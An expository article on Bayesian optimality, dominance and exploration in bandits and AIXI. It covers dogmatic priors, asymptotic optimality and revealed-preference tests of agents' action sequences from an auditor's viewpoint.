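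Passing also does not show that an agent has a prior. In *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, Kuzmics (2017) finds that people who follow Wald's approach when they cannot attach probabilities to the possibilities always choose as if they were maximizing expected utility under some prior. This holds even if they use Wald's minmax rule, which guards against the worst case. In the ten-round game, an agent that wants the highest guaranteed total never tries the risky arm, because avoiding it guarantees 5 coins. It behaves like an agent with p below 1/11, although it never considered how likely "good" was. Another agent without a prior might minimize the largest gap between what it earns and the best possible total. It would try the risky arm in the first round with probability 10/11, and an auditor would infer a prior of exactly 1/11 from its behavior.

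### Adding environments

Suppose the designer of the delayed agent objects that the list of environments was too short because some machines need time to warm up. The parties add a "late" environment, in which the risky arm yields 0 in rounds one to four and 1 from round five on. They must also add a fourth policy to the table, which tries the risky arm in round one and, if it yields 0, tries it again in round five.

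| Policy | Good | Bad | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try at once | 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Never try | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First try in round five | 8 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Try at once, retry in round five | 10 | 4 | 7.5 |

Waiting until round five is optimal for an agent certain of "late", so the delayed trial is now Bayes-optimal. As the stubborn agent shows, being optimal under a prior that is certain of one outcome proves little, but the delayed trial is also optimal under less extreme priors. With probabilities of 10% for "good", 30% for "bad" and 60% for "late", it averages 6.95 coins, against 6.7 for trying twice and about 5 for the other two strategies. This prior gives all three cases a positive probability, so the delayed trial is also undominated.

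The new environment doesn't have to be likely. If "good" has probability 1/11, "bad" 6/7 and "late" the remaining 4/77, or about 5.2%, then trying at once, never trying and the delayed trial all average exactly 5 coins, and the fourth policy averages less. If an auditor concedes only a 5% chance of "late", the designer still can't defend the delayed trial as optimal, but conceding 4/77 gives the designer a complete defense. Only the list of possible environments has changed, while the agent, its behavior and the rewards are the same as before.

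The longer list still rules out some policies. An agent that first tries the arm in round six earns half a coin less than the delayed agent in "good" and "late", and the same in "bad". But the designer can extend the list to eleven environments, one for each round in which the arm might start to pay and one in which it never pays. Every possible starting round is then optimal under some prior.

In the extreme case, the environments are all 1,024 sequences of ones and zeros that the risky arm could produce in ten rounds. If the prior gives each sequence the same probability, the next risky pull pays half a coin on average, whatever the agent has seen. The safe arm pays the same, so every policy is worth exactly 5 coins and is Bayes-optimal. Since the prior is positive on all 1,024 environments, every policy is also undominated, including the one that leaves after a win and stays after a loss.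 Wald's theorem still holds for these environments, but it doesn't exclude any policy.

The environment class therefore determines which behavior the test can rule out. When the prior is unrestricted, the auditor can hold the designer only to the list of environments, so the two sides need to agree on that list before the agent plays. They can argue about it using evidence, such as whether anyone has ever seen a machine that starts paying in round five. They also need to agree on what the agent could observe. An agent with a private tip about the warm-up time would have a good reason to wait, so a dominance argument is harder to make when the agent's information is unknown.

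### Infinitely many environments

An infinite class can still exclude policies. Let the risky arm pay one coin with a fixed but unknown probability θ, anywhere from 0 to 1. Consider again the agent that tries the arm at once, leaves it for good after a win and stays with it after a loss. Compare it with an agent that does the reverse. Over the ten rounds, the second agent's average total is higher by

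18(θ − ½)²

which is positive at every payoff rate except one half, where it is zero. So the second agent dominates the first. A designer could defend the first agent by claiming certainty that θ is exactly one half, in which case all policies tie, but on this list such a prior ignores every other environment. On the list of 1,024 sequences, the same expectation of fair, independent pulls gives every environment positive weight. Whether a prior counts as ruling things out thus depends on how the parties divide the possibilities into environments.

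Dominance also rules out subtler errors when the win rate can take a continuum of values. Polson and Zantedeschi open with an agent that forecasts the next win or loss by the raw frequency of wins so far, and incurs a penalty that grows without limit as the probability it gave to the actual outcome approaches zero. After only wins, this agent gives a loss zero probability, so its expected penalty is infinite at every rate strictly between 0 and 1. Adding half a win and half a loss to the counts keeps the expected penalty finite, and therefore lower, at each of those rates.

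With fixed payoff rates and ten rounds, average rewards are continuous in θ and the range of θ is compact, so undominated policies are still Bayes-optimal under ordinary priors. Without such conditions, an undominated policy may not be Bayes-optimal under any ordinary prior. In a standard example, an agent must estimate a mean, which could be any real number, from one normally distributed measurement with variance 1, under squared error. Reporting the measurement itself is undominated. Under a normal prior with mean zero and variance v, however, the Bayes-optimal estimate is the measurement multiplied by v/(v + 1). As v grows, this factor approaches 1, so reporting the measurement is a limit of Bayes-optimal rules, but it is not Bayes-optimal under any single ordinary prior.

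Being a limit of Bayes rules is a weaker justification for a rule than being Bayes-optimal under some prior. Duanmu and Roy note that under some regularity conditions every undominated rule is a limit of Bayes rules, but that such a limit may itself be dominated. Charles Stein showed this for the same problem with several means. When an agent estimates three or more means at once, another rule has a lower total error than the plain report, whatever the true means are.

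Duanmu and colleagues restore the link without any regularity conditions by allowing priors to assign infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. They prove that every undominated policy is optimal, among the ordinary policies, under such a prior that gives every environment at least infinitesimal weight.

A bet shows why infinitesimal probabilities help. A machine will break in some round, with no upper limit on which. The agent may decline to bet or name a round n, winning one coin if the machine breaks by then and losing one if it lasts longer. Declining is undominated, because any way of choosing n, even at random, loses on average against a machine that lasts long enough. But declining is not optimal under any ordinary prior, since every such prior puts more than half its probability on the rounds up to some n, and naming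 that n is a favorable bet. A prior with infinitesimal probabilities can assign only an infinitesimal total probability to the rounds up to any ordinary n. Under that prior, every bet is almost certain to lose, so declining is optimal.

With a finite list of environments, an auditor can prove that a policy is dominated by showing that no prior supports it. With an infinite list, that isn't enough, because the policy may need a prior that ordinary probability theory doesn't allow, so the auditor has to find a policy that dominates it. For some lists, no such policy exists. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that every policy is undominated in the class of all computable environments.

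## A prior that justifies almost any policy: Leike and Hutter's theorem

The class of all computable environments contains, roughly, every world that a computer program could simulate, including slot machines with fixed payoffs, machines that need time to warm up, and machines that shut down for good if the player pulls the wrong lever. In 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI as the ideal agent for this class. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy under a prior that gives every computable environment a positive probability, so it never rules out the true one. It is uncomputable, but theorists use it as a model of a very capable learner. Leike and Hutter proved that a technical choice in the prior can make AIXI imitate nearly any policy, even though AIXI's exploration should have the strongest claim to being called optimal.

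### AIXI and its universal machine

The prior goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 weighted hypotheses by the length of the programs that generate them. A universal machine (a computer that can run any program) fed random bits will run a given n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so an environment that needs 20 bits gets about a thousand times the weight of one that needs 30. The weighted average of all the environments is the universal mixture ξ, and AIXI maximizes expected discounted reward under ξ. Leike and Hutter scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and define a policy's value as a weighted average of its future rewards, so values also lie between 0 and 1.

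This definition doesn't specify the machine, and program lengths depend on the machine. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives a drastic example. Suppose a string s records the results of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, s almost certainly has no short program, so its probability is about 2 to the power of minus one million. A second machine prints s when its input is "0". When the input starts with "1", it deletes that digit and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. This second machine is also universal, but it gives s a probability of more than one half.

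The choice of machine matters less for pure prediction. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of bits, changing the machine changes the bound on its total number of errors by only a constant. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so the data eventually correct a bad prior, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions correctly, but generally not the value of actions it never tries.

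### The punishing environment

Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any positive number ε, there is another universal mixture ξ′ that makes the next action of π the only optimal one, as long as the agent has followed π so far and the value of continuing with π under ξ exceeds ε. They call the corresponding prior dogmatic, and their proof shows how to construct it.

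1. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν pays 0, and it pays 0 forever after. (Leike and Hutter call this "hell".) Because π is computable, ν belongs to the class.
2. Mix the two: ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. The weights add up to (1 + ε)/2, and dividing by that sum gives ν a share of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ a share of ε/(1 + ε). The mixture is still universal, since every environment keeps at least a fraction ε/2 of its original weight.
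3. Update on experience. Bayes' rule multiplies each share by the probability that the component gave to the observations. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability, so the share of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) forever.
4. Compare the options. Both components agree about the value of following π, which is above ε. If the agent departs from π, ν contributes nothing and ξ contributes at most 1 times its share. Departing is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

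The agent would learn a lot from a single departure, because any reward above zero would refute ν. But if ν is true, the agent learns this too late to use it. The value-of-information rule for the two slot machines assumed that a bad pull wastes one round and that the agent can then go back to the safe machine, but under the dogmatic prior, the agent believes it probably can't go back.

The proof treats the mixture ξ itself as an environment, which might look like a loophole. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, avoids this step by pairing each environment with a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows π but gives no reward after the agent deviates, then shifting most of the prior weight to the copies.

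### Stuck on a mediocre arm

Suppose the left arm of a bandit always pays 0.3 coins and the right arm always pays 0.9. Let π be "always pull left", and set ε = 0.1. The punishing environment starts with a probability of 1/1.1, or about 0.909. Once the agent has learned what the left arm pays, it values staying at about 0.3 and pulling the right arm at 0.091 at most, so it stays and gives up 0.6 coins on every pull. After a thousand pulls, the probability of the punishing environment is still 0.909.

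The agent does not need to be that pessimistic to get stuck on this arm. Any share above 0.7 is enough, because the remaining probability would add less than 0.3 to the expected value even if it were all on receiving the maximum reward forever.

If the left arm's reward were only 0.05, the theorem would no longer apply, and the agent's choice would depend on the right arm's expected reward under ξ. If that is 0.8, trying the right arm is worth 0.8/11, or about 0.073, so the agent tries it, receives 0.9 and immediately rules out the punishing environment. If it is 0.4, trying the right arm is worth only about 0.036, so the agent stays with the left. An auditor who controls the rewards could therefore get the agent to test the dogma by lowering the left arm's reward far enough, but just watching the agent will not reveal whether the dogma is false.

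A dogmatic prior can also justify too much exploration. Let π alternate forever between the left arm and a third arm that has never produced a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the policy's value is about 0.14 just before it pulls the third arm and 0.16 just before it pulls the left arm. Both values exceed 0.1, so the same construction makes the alternation uniquely optimal. The designer can tell the auditor that the agent keeps testing the third arm because, under its prior, stopping would probably end all rewards.

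### Finite lifetimes and ties

The results are stronger if the agent cares about only a fixed number of steps, m. The number of possible histories is then finite, and π has a positive expected value after each of them, so one can choose an ε below the smallest of these values. Leike and Hutter conclude that for every policy there is a universal prior under which that policy's actions are the only optimal ones, along all the histories it can produce within its lifetime. The policy need not even be computable, because a finite table can store its first m steps. (The theorem concerns policies that don't randomize.)

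This removes a safeguard that worked when there were only a few environments. In the ten-round game, an auditor could require the prior to give every environment positive probability, and so reject the agent that kept playing a losing arm. Universal priors all meet that requirement but can still justify such a policy.

Leike and Hutter also construct a single prior, the indifference prior, under which all policies are optimal at once. The agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1. Their modified machine reads the first m bits of its program as a scrambling key, with one bit for each action. It flips the action if the bit is 1 and leaves it alone if the bit is 0. The bits are random, so for m = 2 the keys 00, 01, 10 and 11 each have probability one quarter. Whatever two actions the agent chooses, the world behind the scrambler is equally likely to receive each of the four possible pairs. Every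 policy therefore has the same expected reward.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge a weakness in the construction. The machine depends on m and has no program of m bits or fewer. If the agent's lifetime exceeds the length of the machine's key, the tie breaks.

The prior-free test of dominance excludes no policy in this class. If some policy ρ dominated π, the two would choose different actions after some history that both could produce. Consider an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. π gets more reward than ρ in this environment, so ρ does not dominate π. Leike and Hutter call this the "buddy environment". It is computable even if π is not, because it only needs to store one finite history and one action. Leike extends the proof to policies that randomize.

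In the ten-round game, trying the risky arm at once dominated trying it later when the arm could only be good or bad. This dominance disappears if we add a buddy environment that pays 1 coin in every round if the agent plays safe in round one, and nothing otherwise. There, the delayed agent earns 10 coins and the prompt agent earns none. Such an environment has only finitely many states, so every policy is also undominated in much smaller classes than AIXI's.

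Scoring agents by their average performance still depends on the prior. Shane Legg and Hutter defined the intelligence of a policy as its average value over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses AIXI's own prior. But for any version of AIXI that doesn't randomize, Leike and Hutter construct another universal prior under which it scores close to 0 and the best policy scores close to 1. This prior puts nearly all its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to maximum reward forever. Under yet another prior, doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

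### Where the theorem stops

If the agent's lifetime is infinite, π must be computable, but this hardly limits a designer, since any policy that someone can run is computable. The requirement that π be worth more than ε matters more, but the designer can choose a very small ε. Discounting also helps, because late steps count for little. At a discount factor of 0.9, the first 29 steps carry about 95 percent of the total weight. A prior that makes the agent follow π for those steps therefore keeps the agent's value within 0.05 of π's in every environment.

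An agent with a very short horizon can overcome a dogmatic prior in prediction tasks. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. An agent with a π-dogmatic prior earns 1/3 per bit on average, which is worse than random guessing. But Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at this task if it always plans only one step ahead. The condition on ε makes this possible because, when π is about to guess wrong, the agent has learned to expect almost nothing from that guess and has no later rewards to lose. The same horizon doesn't help on the mediocre arm, where the agent takes its 0.3 coins.

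The most useful exception is a class of environments without permanent punishment. In a Markov decision process, the next outcome depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The process is ergodic if nothing the agent does can permanently cut it off from a state. Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal agent with a positive prior over finite ergodic processes does learn to act optimally, provided that its effective horizon keeps growing. The effective horizon is the number of upcoming steps that account for all but a small fraction of the remaining discounted weight. With a constant discount factor of 0.99, the next 230 steps always account for 90 percent of that weight. Leike mentions a discount function that falls more slowly, e^(−√t)/√t, under which the number of steps needed to reach 90 percent grows from about 51 at step 100 to about 466 at step 10,000.

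Growth matters because exploring a finite ergodic process to a given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps. As the horizon lengthens, those steps account for a vanishing share of the future reward the agent cares about. If the horizon stays bounded, a dogmatic prior can again lock the agent into a policy, since a punishment only has to outlast the horizon. Leike also stresses that the prior must include only ergodic processes, because an agent that believes in permanent punishment can stay locked in even when the true environment is a harmless bandit.

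If the parties agree on finite ergodic processes, a growing horizon and positive priors, an auditor could use this result to show that an agent that settles permanently on the worse of two arms is not Bayes-optimal. The guarantee concerns only the long run, so the auditor couldn't show this from the agent's first hundred pulls.

Even a carefully chosen prior cannot produce this kind of learning across all computable environments. Laurent Orseau proved that for every universal prior there is an environment in which the Bayes-optimal agent's value eventually stays one half below the best possible. In the proof, exploring makes the agent give up nearly all the reward it could earn within its effective horizon. After some number of attempts, it decides that its current strategy is good enough and stops exploring. An environment that has looked the same until then can later start to reward exploration,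 and the agent will never find out. The dogmatic prior is an extreme case of a failure to explore that AIXI has under any prior.

### Charging for complexity

One could object that the dogmatic prior is contrived. An auditor could demand a simple one, which for AIXI means a universal machine not too different from some ordinary reference machine. Leike and Hutter measure the difference by the number of extra bits that one machine needs to run the other's programs. If the reference machine can run the designer's machine with c extra bits, the designer's choice raises no environment's weight by more than a factor of 2ᶜ relative to the reference machine. If the designer's machine can run the reference machine with d extra bits, the choice lowers no environment's weight by more than a factor of 2ᵈ.

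The dogmatic prior passes the second check cheaply, even for small values of ε:

| ε | Share of the punishing environment | Most that a departure can be worth | Upper bound on d, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 10 |

The first check takes more work, because the bound on c includes the length of the shortest description of π. Suppose that on the reference machine a world that punishes leaving the left arm takes 20 bits more to describe than an ordinary bandit, so the odds of the punishing world are about one in a million. If the auditor allows c = 10 and d = 4, the designer can raise those odds to at most 1 in 64. But they would have to be at least two to one to keep the agent on the arm that yields 0.3 when the other is expected to yield 0.9. The limits therefore rule out this defense,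 much as a cap on pseudo-observations did for the untried slot machine.

Unfortunately, a complexity penalty least affects the behavior that an auditor of exploration cares about, because "always pull left" is among the shortest possible policies. A complexity limit strict enough to exclude the dogmatic prior that justifies it would also exclude many priors that contain real knowledge about the task.

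The limits also depend on the reference machine, and nobody has found a neutral one. Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines emulate each other. The machine rigged to print s can emulate the ordinary machine after a single extra digit, while the ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string to emulate the rigged one. Müller therefore imagined a random walk in which each machine reads random bits and becomes whatever machine those bits make it emulate. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, contrived machines would be rare, and the frequencies would measure how natural each machine is.

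Müller proved that no such stable distribution exists for the set of all machines. There is an infinite chain of universal machines in which each emulates the next with a probability that rises quickly toward 1 along the chain, so the walk can move along it and never return. Some restricted sets of machines do have stable distributions, but renaming the outputs of every machine in such a set gives another set that could equally be called natural. Müller expects any other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine to fail for the same reason.

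Recent work disagrees about how much this matters. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI's prior as "not an arbitrary choice", since algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. Those principles support giving shorter programs more weight, but they don't determine which machine measures the length. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues instead that no prior is truly universal, because every prior expresses inductive assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how a bad choice can stop AIXI from ever acting optimally.

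*The Wrong Razor* (2026) strengthens the objection to simplicity by showing that, for any finite set of hypotheses, every prior that is positive on all of them is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior under some encoding of the hypotheses. For example, to approximate the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, we can choose a code that makes the punishing environment the simplest hypothesis, with a one-bit codeword, and gives the ordinary mixture a four-bit codeword. The weights are then 1/2 and 1/16, or 8/9 and 1/9 after rescaling, which is enough to keep the agent on the mediocre arm.

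*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) averages over machines, which replaces the choice of a machine with the choice of a prior over machines. It finds that if this prior covers all universal machines, the method yields the same class of priors over data as before. The paper concludes that if some group of machines has desirable properties for induction, it can't be a group that allows arbitrary weights.

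### Good priors and forced exploration

One could instead accept that some priors are bad and give the agent experience that corrects them. An operator might force the agent to pull the right arm during a training phase. A single reward of 0.9 would then rule out the punishing environment, and the agent would switch.

This works against the dogma in the example, but a designer can write another that survives the training. Let π be "do as the operator directs for a thousand rounds, then always pull left". The matching punishing environment predicts the training phase correctly and gives zero reward only for departures from π after round 1,000. Forced exploration cannot refute it, because it makes no distinctive prediction until the forced exploration ends. To know that a training phase is long enough, the operator must already know that the prior gives little weight to such environments.

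Some also argue that a good prior makes forced exploration unnecessary, because the agent would then explore the right amount by itself. Critics answer that certifying a prior may be harder than choosing a sensible minimum rate of exploration. But the right rate depends on the prior too. If an experiment would destroy the laboratory under one of two possible theories, whether to run it depends on how probable that theory is, which a fixed rate of exploration ignores.

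The dogmatic theorem shows only that bad universal priors exist, and a designer would normally have to build one on purpose. An everyday programming language, with nothing peculiar added, might therefore give a good enough prior. In an audit, though, the designer's purpose is in doubt, and a designer who may pick the language after seeing the behavior can pick one that justifies it.

Bad priors may also arise by accident. In the comments on the essay *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, a defender of AIXI as a research tool concedes that a harmful hypothesis with too much prior weight could leave the agent permanently wrong about how its rewards arise and make errors harder to correct through exploration.

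### Asymptotic optimality and its traps

Leike recommends a standard that is defined without a prior. A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, its value converges to the best value achievable from the agent's current situation. The weak version requires only that the average shortfall over time goes to zero. Orseau showed that AIXI does not meet the standard, but two related agents meet some form of it. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp acts like a Bayes-optimal agent except when it expects to gain enough information, when it explores for a whole effective horizon. It meets the weak version if the horizon doesn't grow too fast. Thompson sampling draws one environment at random from the posterior, follows the best policy for that environment over an effective horizon, then draws again. Leike proves that its expected shortfall goes to zero.

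An agent using Thompson sampling would soon leave the mediocre arm. With ε = 0.1, each draw has a 1 in 11 chance of picking an environment without the threat. If the right arm is best in all of those environments, the agent tries it after eleven draws on average, whether or not the threat is real.

That indifference to danger follows from the standard. A path that was closed yesterday may be open today, so an asymptotically optimal agent must keep exploring forever, each time for an entire effective horizon. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a 2021 theorem that such an agent must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful.

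An agent can even achieve asymptotic optimality by falling into a trap it can't escape. All its actions are then equally bad, so each is optimal in its situation. Leike sums up the dilemma in wording suggested by Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

If the agent is judged by its total reward, falling into the trap counts as a loss, but no policy can pass this test in general. Suppose one button leads to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Whichever button it presses, there is an environment in which it loses 1 unit of reward per round forever. Leike shows that if the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes, and the discounting meets some conditions, an agent with a vanishing expected shortfall also has a vanishing average loss per round compared with the best policy.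 To rely on this result, the auditor again has to restrict the class of environments.

An agent can also fail to be asymptotically optimal because it sensibly limits its exploration. Leike describes a bandit with one arm that is known to be nearly perfect and n others, of which exactly one is perfect and the rest give no reward. Suppose the known arm gives a reward of 0.99 and n is 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Bayes-optimal agent stays on the known arm and loses one unit of reward per hundred pulls relative to the perfect arm. Thompson sampling loses about fifty units while searching for the perfect arm, but it is the only one of the two that ends up there.

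Another defect of the standard is that no finite record can show that an agent violates it. The standard ignores any finite number of steps, so an agent that plays the mediocre arm for its first million rounds can still be asymptotically optimal.

Ebtekar and Cohen accept the trade-off and use pessimism deliberately. Their agent's prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large, although true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a run of high rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose by trying anything new. If L is 9 and the agent is earning 0.9 per step, it will refuse a novel plan that it thinks has more than a 1 percent chance of leading to −9 per step forever, even if the plan would otherwise earn the maximum of 1 per step.

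The exploration comes from trusted mentors, who may be people or other AI systems. At step t, a mentor takes over for a stretch with probability t to the power of −1/3, which is 10 percent at step 1,000 and 1 percent at step 1,000,000. A mentor also takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually matches or outperforms its best mentor at almost all times. An auditor who saw only the agent's own choices would find almost no exploration and a prior that justifies it. But the designer declared the pessimistic prior in advance and specified who would explore instead.

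## An abandoned investment: what a known payoff can rule out

The dogmatic prior depends on an imagined world in which any departure from the chosen policy ends all reward. A designer can't add such a world if the designer and the agent already know the payoff of every course of action in every possible state of the world. De Oliveira and Lamba study this situation, leaving the agent's prior and information unspecified. In each of a fixed number of periods, the agent receives a signal and then acts. A sequence of actions is rationalizable if the designer can find a prior and a process for generating signals under which an optimizing agent takes that sequence with positive probability.

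### Good news followed by bad news

In the first example, a chief executive can invest in a project in two rounds, each costing 1 unit. If the executive pays for both, the project returns 4 units in a good state and nothing in a bad one.

| State | Don't invest | Invest, then pull back | Invest twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Bad | 0 | −1 | −2 |

If the executive invests once and then pulls back, the investment loses 1 unit in either state, while not investing would have lost nothing. De Oliveira and Lamba call such a sequence "apparently dominated", because another sequence (or a random mixture of sequences) does better in every state.

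The executive still has a defense. Suppose the probability of the good state is 0.8 after a first report, and a second report is due before the next round. There is a 7/8 chance that the second report will raise the probability to 0.9, and a 1/8 chance that it will lower it to 0.1. (These average to 0.8, as Bayes' rule requires.) After good news, investing again gives an expected total of 1.6, and after bad news the executive can pull back and lose 1. The first investment is worth 1.275 on average, so the executive makes it. Then the second report is bad. Continuing would now give an expected total of −1.6, so pulling back and losing 1 is also the right choice.

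Critics who compare only the first two columns of the table miss the 2 units that the executive hoped to earn. Each of the three sequences in this example can be justified by some choice of prior and signals, so no single observation could count against the executive.

The same defense would justify the delayed trial in the ten-round game if the agent received news while it waited. An agent that gives "good" a probability of 5 percent is right to start with the safe arm, and right to try the risky arm in round five if a message before then raises that probability to one half.

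### A firm that waits

In the second example, known payoffs do rule something out. A firm can bet on one of two technologies, X or Y, either now or one period later. A bet on the better technology pays 5 and a bet on the other pays 3, but waiting multiplies the payoff by the discount factor γ. The auditor sees the firm wait and wants to know what this reveals about γ.

Waiting brings at most 5γ, and an immediate bet brings at least 3, so γ must be at least 3/5. The auditor can get a tighter bound by considering a firm that tosses a coin and bets at once. Whichever technology is better, this firm gets 4 on average. Waiting is indefensible if 5γ is below 4, so γ must be at least 4/5.

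The argument holds for any prior. If the firm thinks X is better with probability p, an immediate bet on X is worth 3 + 2p and one on Y is worth 5 − 2p. The better bet is always worth at least 4, and exactly 4 only when p is one half, so an even prior is the designer's best choice. With p = 0.7, an immediate bet on X is worth 4.4, and waiting requires a γ of at least 0.88.

The bound can't be higher than 4/5, because a firm with an even prior that expects to learn the answer next period gets 5γ from waiting, which is at least 4 whenever γ is at least 4/5.

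With the untried slot machine, the auditor couldn't tell impatience from pessimism. Here the auditor learns something about the firm's patience, whatever the firm believed. But betting at once doesn't show that a firm is impatient, since a patient firm may already be sure of the answer.

### Deviation rules

The coin toss amounts to the advice "If you are about to wait, toss a coin and bet now." De Oliveira and Lamba call such advice a deviation rule. It replaces every sequence of actions the agent might intend with another sequence, or with a random choice among several. The replacement for an early action may depend only on what the agent intended to do up to that point, because the agent may not yet know what it will do later.

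This requirement excludes some tempting advice. "Bet now on whatever you would bet on next period" would improve on waiting for every γ below 1, but a firm that is waiting for news can't follow it because it doesn't yet know what that bet will be. The executive can't follow "Don't invest if you are going to pull back" for the same reason. The executive could follow "never invest", which saves 1 unit whenever they would have pulled back but gives up 2 units whenever they would have invested twice in the good state.

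De Oliveira and Lamba's Theorem 1 states that a sequence cannot be rationalized exactly when some deviation rule does two things:

1. It strictly improves on that sequence in every state.
2. It doesn't lower the payoff of any other sequence in any state.

They call such a sequence "truly dominated". When γ is below 4/5, waiting and then betting on X is truly dominated. The coin-toss rule replaces its payoffs of 5γ and 3γ with 4. The rule does the same for waiting and then betting on Y, and leaves immediate bets unchanged. Investing and then pulling back is not truly dominated, because any rule that stops the first investment also harms an executive who would have invested twice in the good state.

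One half of the proof uses the fact that an agent can always follow a deviation rule, since doing so requires the agent to know only its own intentions. If a rule never hurts and sometimes helps, an agent that takes the dominated sequence with positive probability would do better by following the rule, so the agent wasn't optimizing.

The other half of the theorem is less obvious. A story here means a prior together with a signal process. If no story justifies a sequence, the agent has a profitable deviation under each story in which it might take that sequence, but the deviation could differ from story to story. The theorem guarantees a single deviation rule that is profitable under all of these stories. To prove it, de Oliveira and Lamba first replace each signal with the action it leads the agent to take. A story then becomes a probability distribution over states and recommended sequences,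 and the agent's possible responses are exactly the deviation rules.

The argument can be framed as a game in which the designer picks a story, the auditor picks a rule, and the auditor's score is the agent's average gain from following the rule. The score is linear in the story's probabilities and in the rule's. In such games the order of moves normally doesn't matter, so if for every story some rule gives a positive average gain, then a single rule must do so for all of them. The standard result doesn't quite apply here, because the sequence's probability can come arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it, so De Oliveira and Lamba prove a lemma to cover this case. With a single period, the requirement about future actions disappears and the result reduces to a simple version of Wald's theorem.

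The auditor thus needs only one deviation rule to reject a sequence, just as the designer needs only one story to defend it. A computer can search for the rule by solving a linear program, because a deviation rule is a table of probabilities that satisfies linear equations and inequalities.

### What else the auditor has to fix

Agreeing on a prior settled the dispute over the untried slot machine, but it doesn't help here. De Oliveira and Lamba point out that any two priors that give every state positive probability justify the same sequences, because a suitable first signal can move the agent from one to the other. If a designer may still invent private news, accepting an auditor's prior doesn't reduce the set of sequences the designer can justify, unless that prior rules out some state.

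The theorem also can't be used to test whether an agent follows Bayes' rule. For a single sequence, the only relevant feature of a belief is which states it rules out. An agent whose beliefs change in ways that Bayes' rule forbids could therefore take the same sequences, as long as it treats the same states as impossible.

The payoffs are known only if the agent's attitude to risk is known too. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that greater risk aversion can make more sequences rationalizable and never makes a rationalizable one indefensible. If the firm in the technology example is risk-averse and values money by its square root, the coin toss is worth as much to it as a certain payment of about 3.94, and waiting becomes defensible at a γ of about 0.79. As risk aversion increases without limit, the value of the toss falls toward its worst outcome of 3, and the bound falls toward 3/5. An auditor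 who knows only the amounts of money can therefore rely on the bound of 3/5, but needs to know the firm's attitude to risk to justify a higher one.

### Data from many firms

Records of many agents can rule out more than a single sequence can. Suppose the auditor knows how many firms in the executive's position took each course, but not which projects were good. Each firm that pulled back lost 1 unit, and each firm that invested twice gained at most 2. If more than two thirds of the firms pulled back, the firms as a group lost money on average, even if every completed project succeeded. They would have done better on average by never investing, so no story can justify their behavior as Bayes-optimal.

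A share of exactly two thirds is possible. Suppose the two states are equally likely and the firms learn nothing before the first round. The second report is always unfavorable in the bad state and unfavorable one third of the time in the good state. Two thirds of firms then get an unfavorable report, which lowers the probability of the good state to 1/4. Continuing and pulling back then both have an expected payoff of −1, so pulling back is optimal. The first investment breaks even on average, so making it is also optimal.

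Theorem 3 generalizes this calculation. For each sequence, the auditor takes a deviation rule's gain in the state where the rule does worst, then averages these gains using the observed shares as weights. The shares cannot be rationalized if and only if some deviation rule has a positive average. If the auditor also sees the state in each case, Theorem 2 replaces the worst-case gains with the actual ones, which makes the test stricter. For example, if 60 percent of firms pull back and 40 percent invest twice, the shares alone can be rationalized. But if half of the completed projects are bad, the firms lost 0.6 units each on average, and "never invest" would have been better. Similarly, if more than a quarter of the abandoned projects were good, the firms should have continued.

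An agreed prior does matter for population data. Suppose the parties know that 90 percent of projects are good. A firm pulls back only if it thinks the probability of the good state is at most 1/4, and across all firms these probabilities must average 0.9. So at most 2/15 of the firms, about 13 percent, can pull back, compared with two thirds when the prior is unrestricted. For one period, *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2024) characterizes which combinations of payoffs, prior and action frequencies are consistent with some information. De Oliveira and Lamba treat several periods with a fixed prior in a companion paper.

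For the technology firms, the informative figure is the share that waits and then bets on one particular technology, say X. This share can be at most

3 − 2/γ

once γ is at least 4/5. De Oliveira and Lamba's introduction describes this as a limit on waiting in general, but their proof covers only waiting followed by one given choice. With an even prior and full news to come, every firm may wait as soon as γ reaches 4/5, and about half of them will then choose X.

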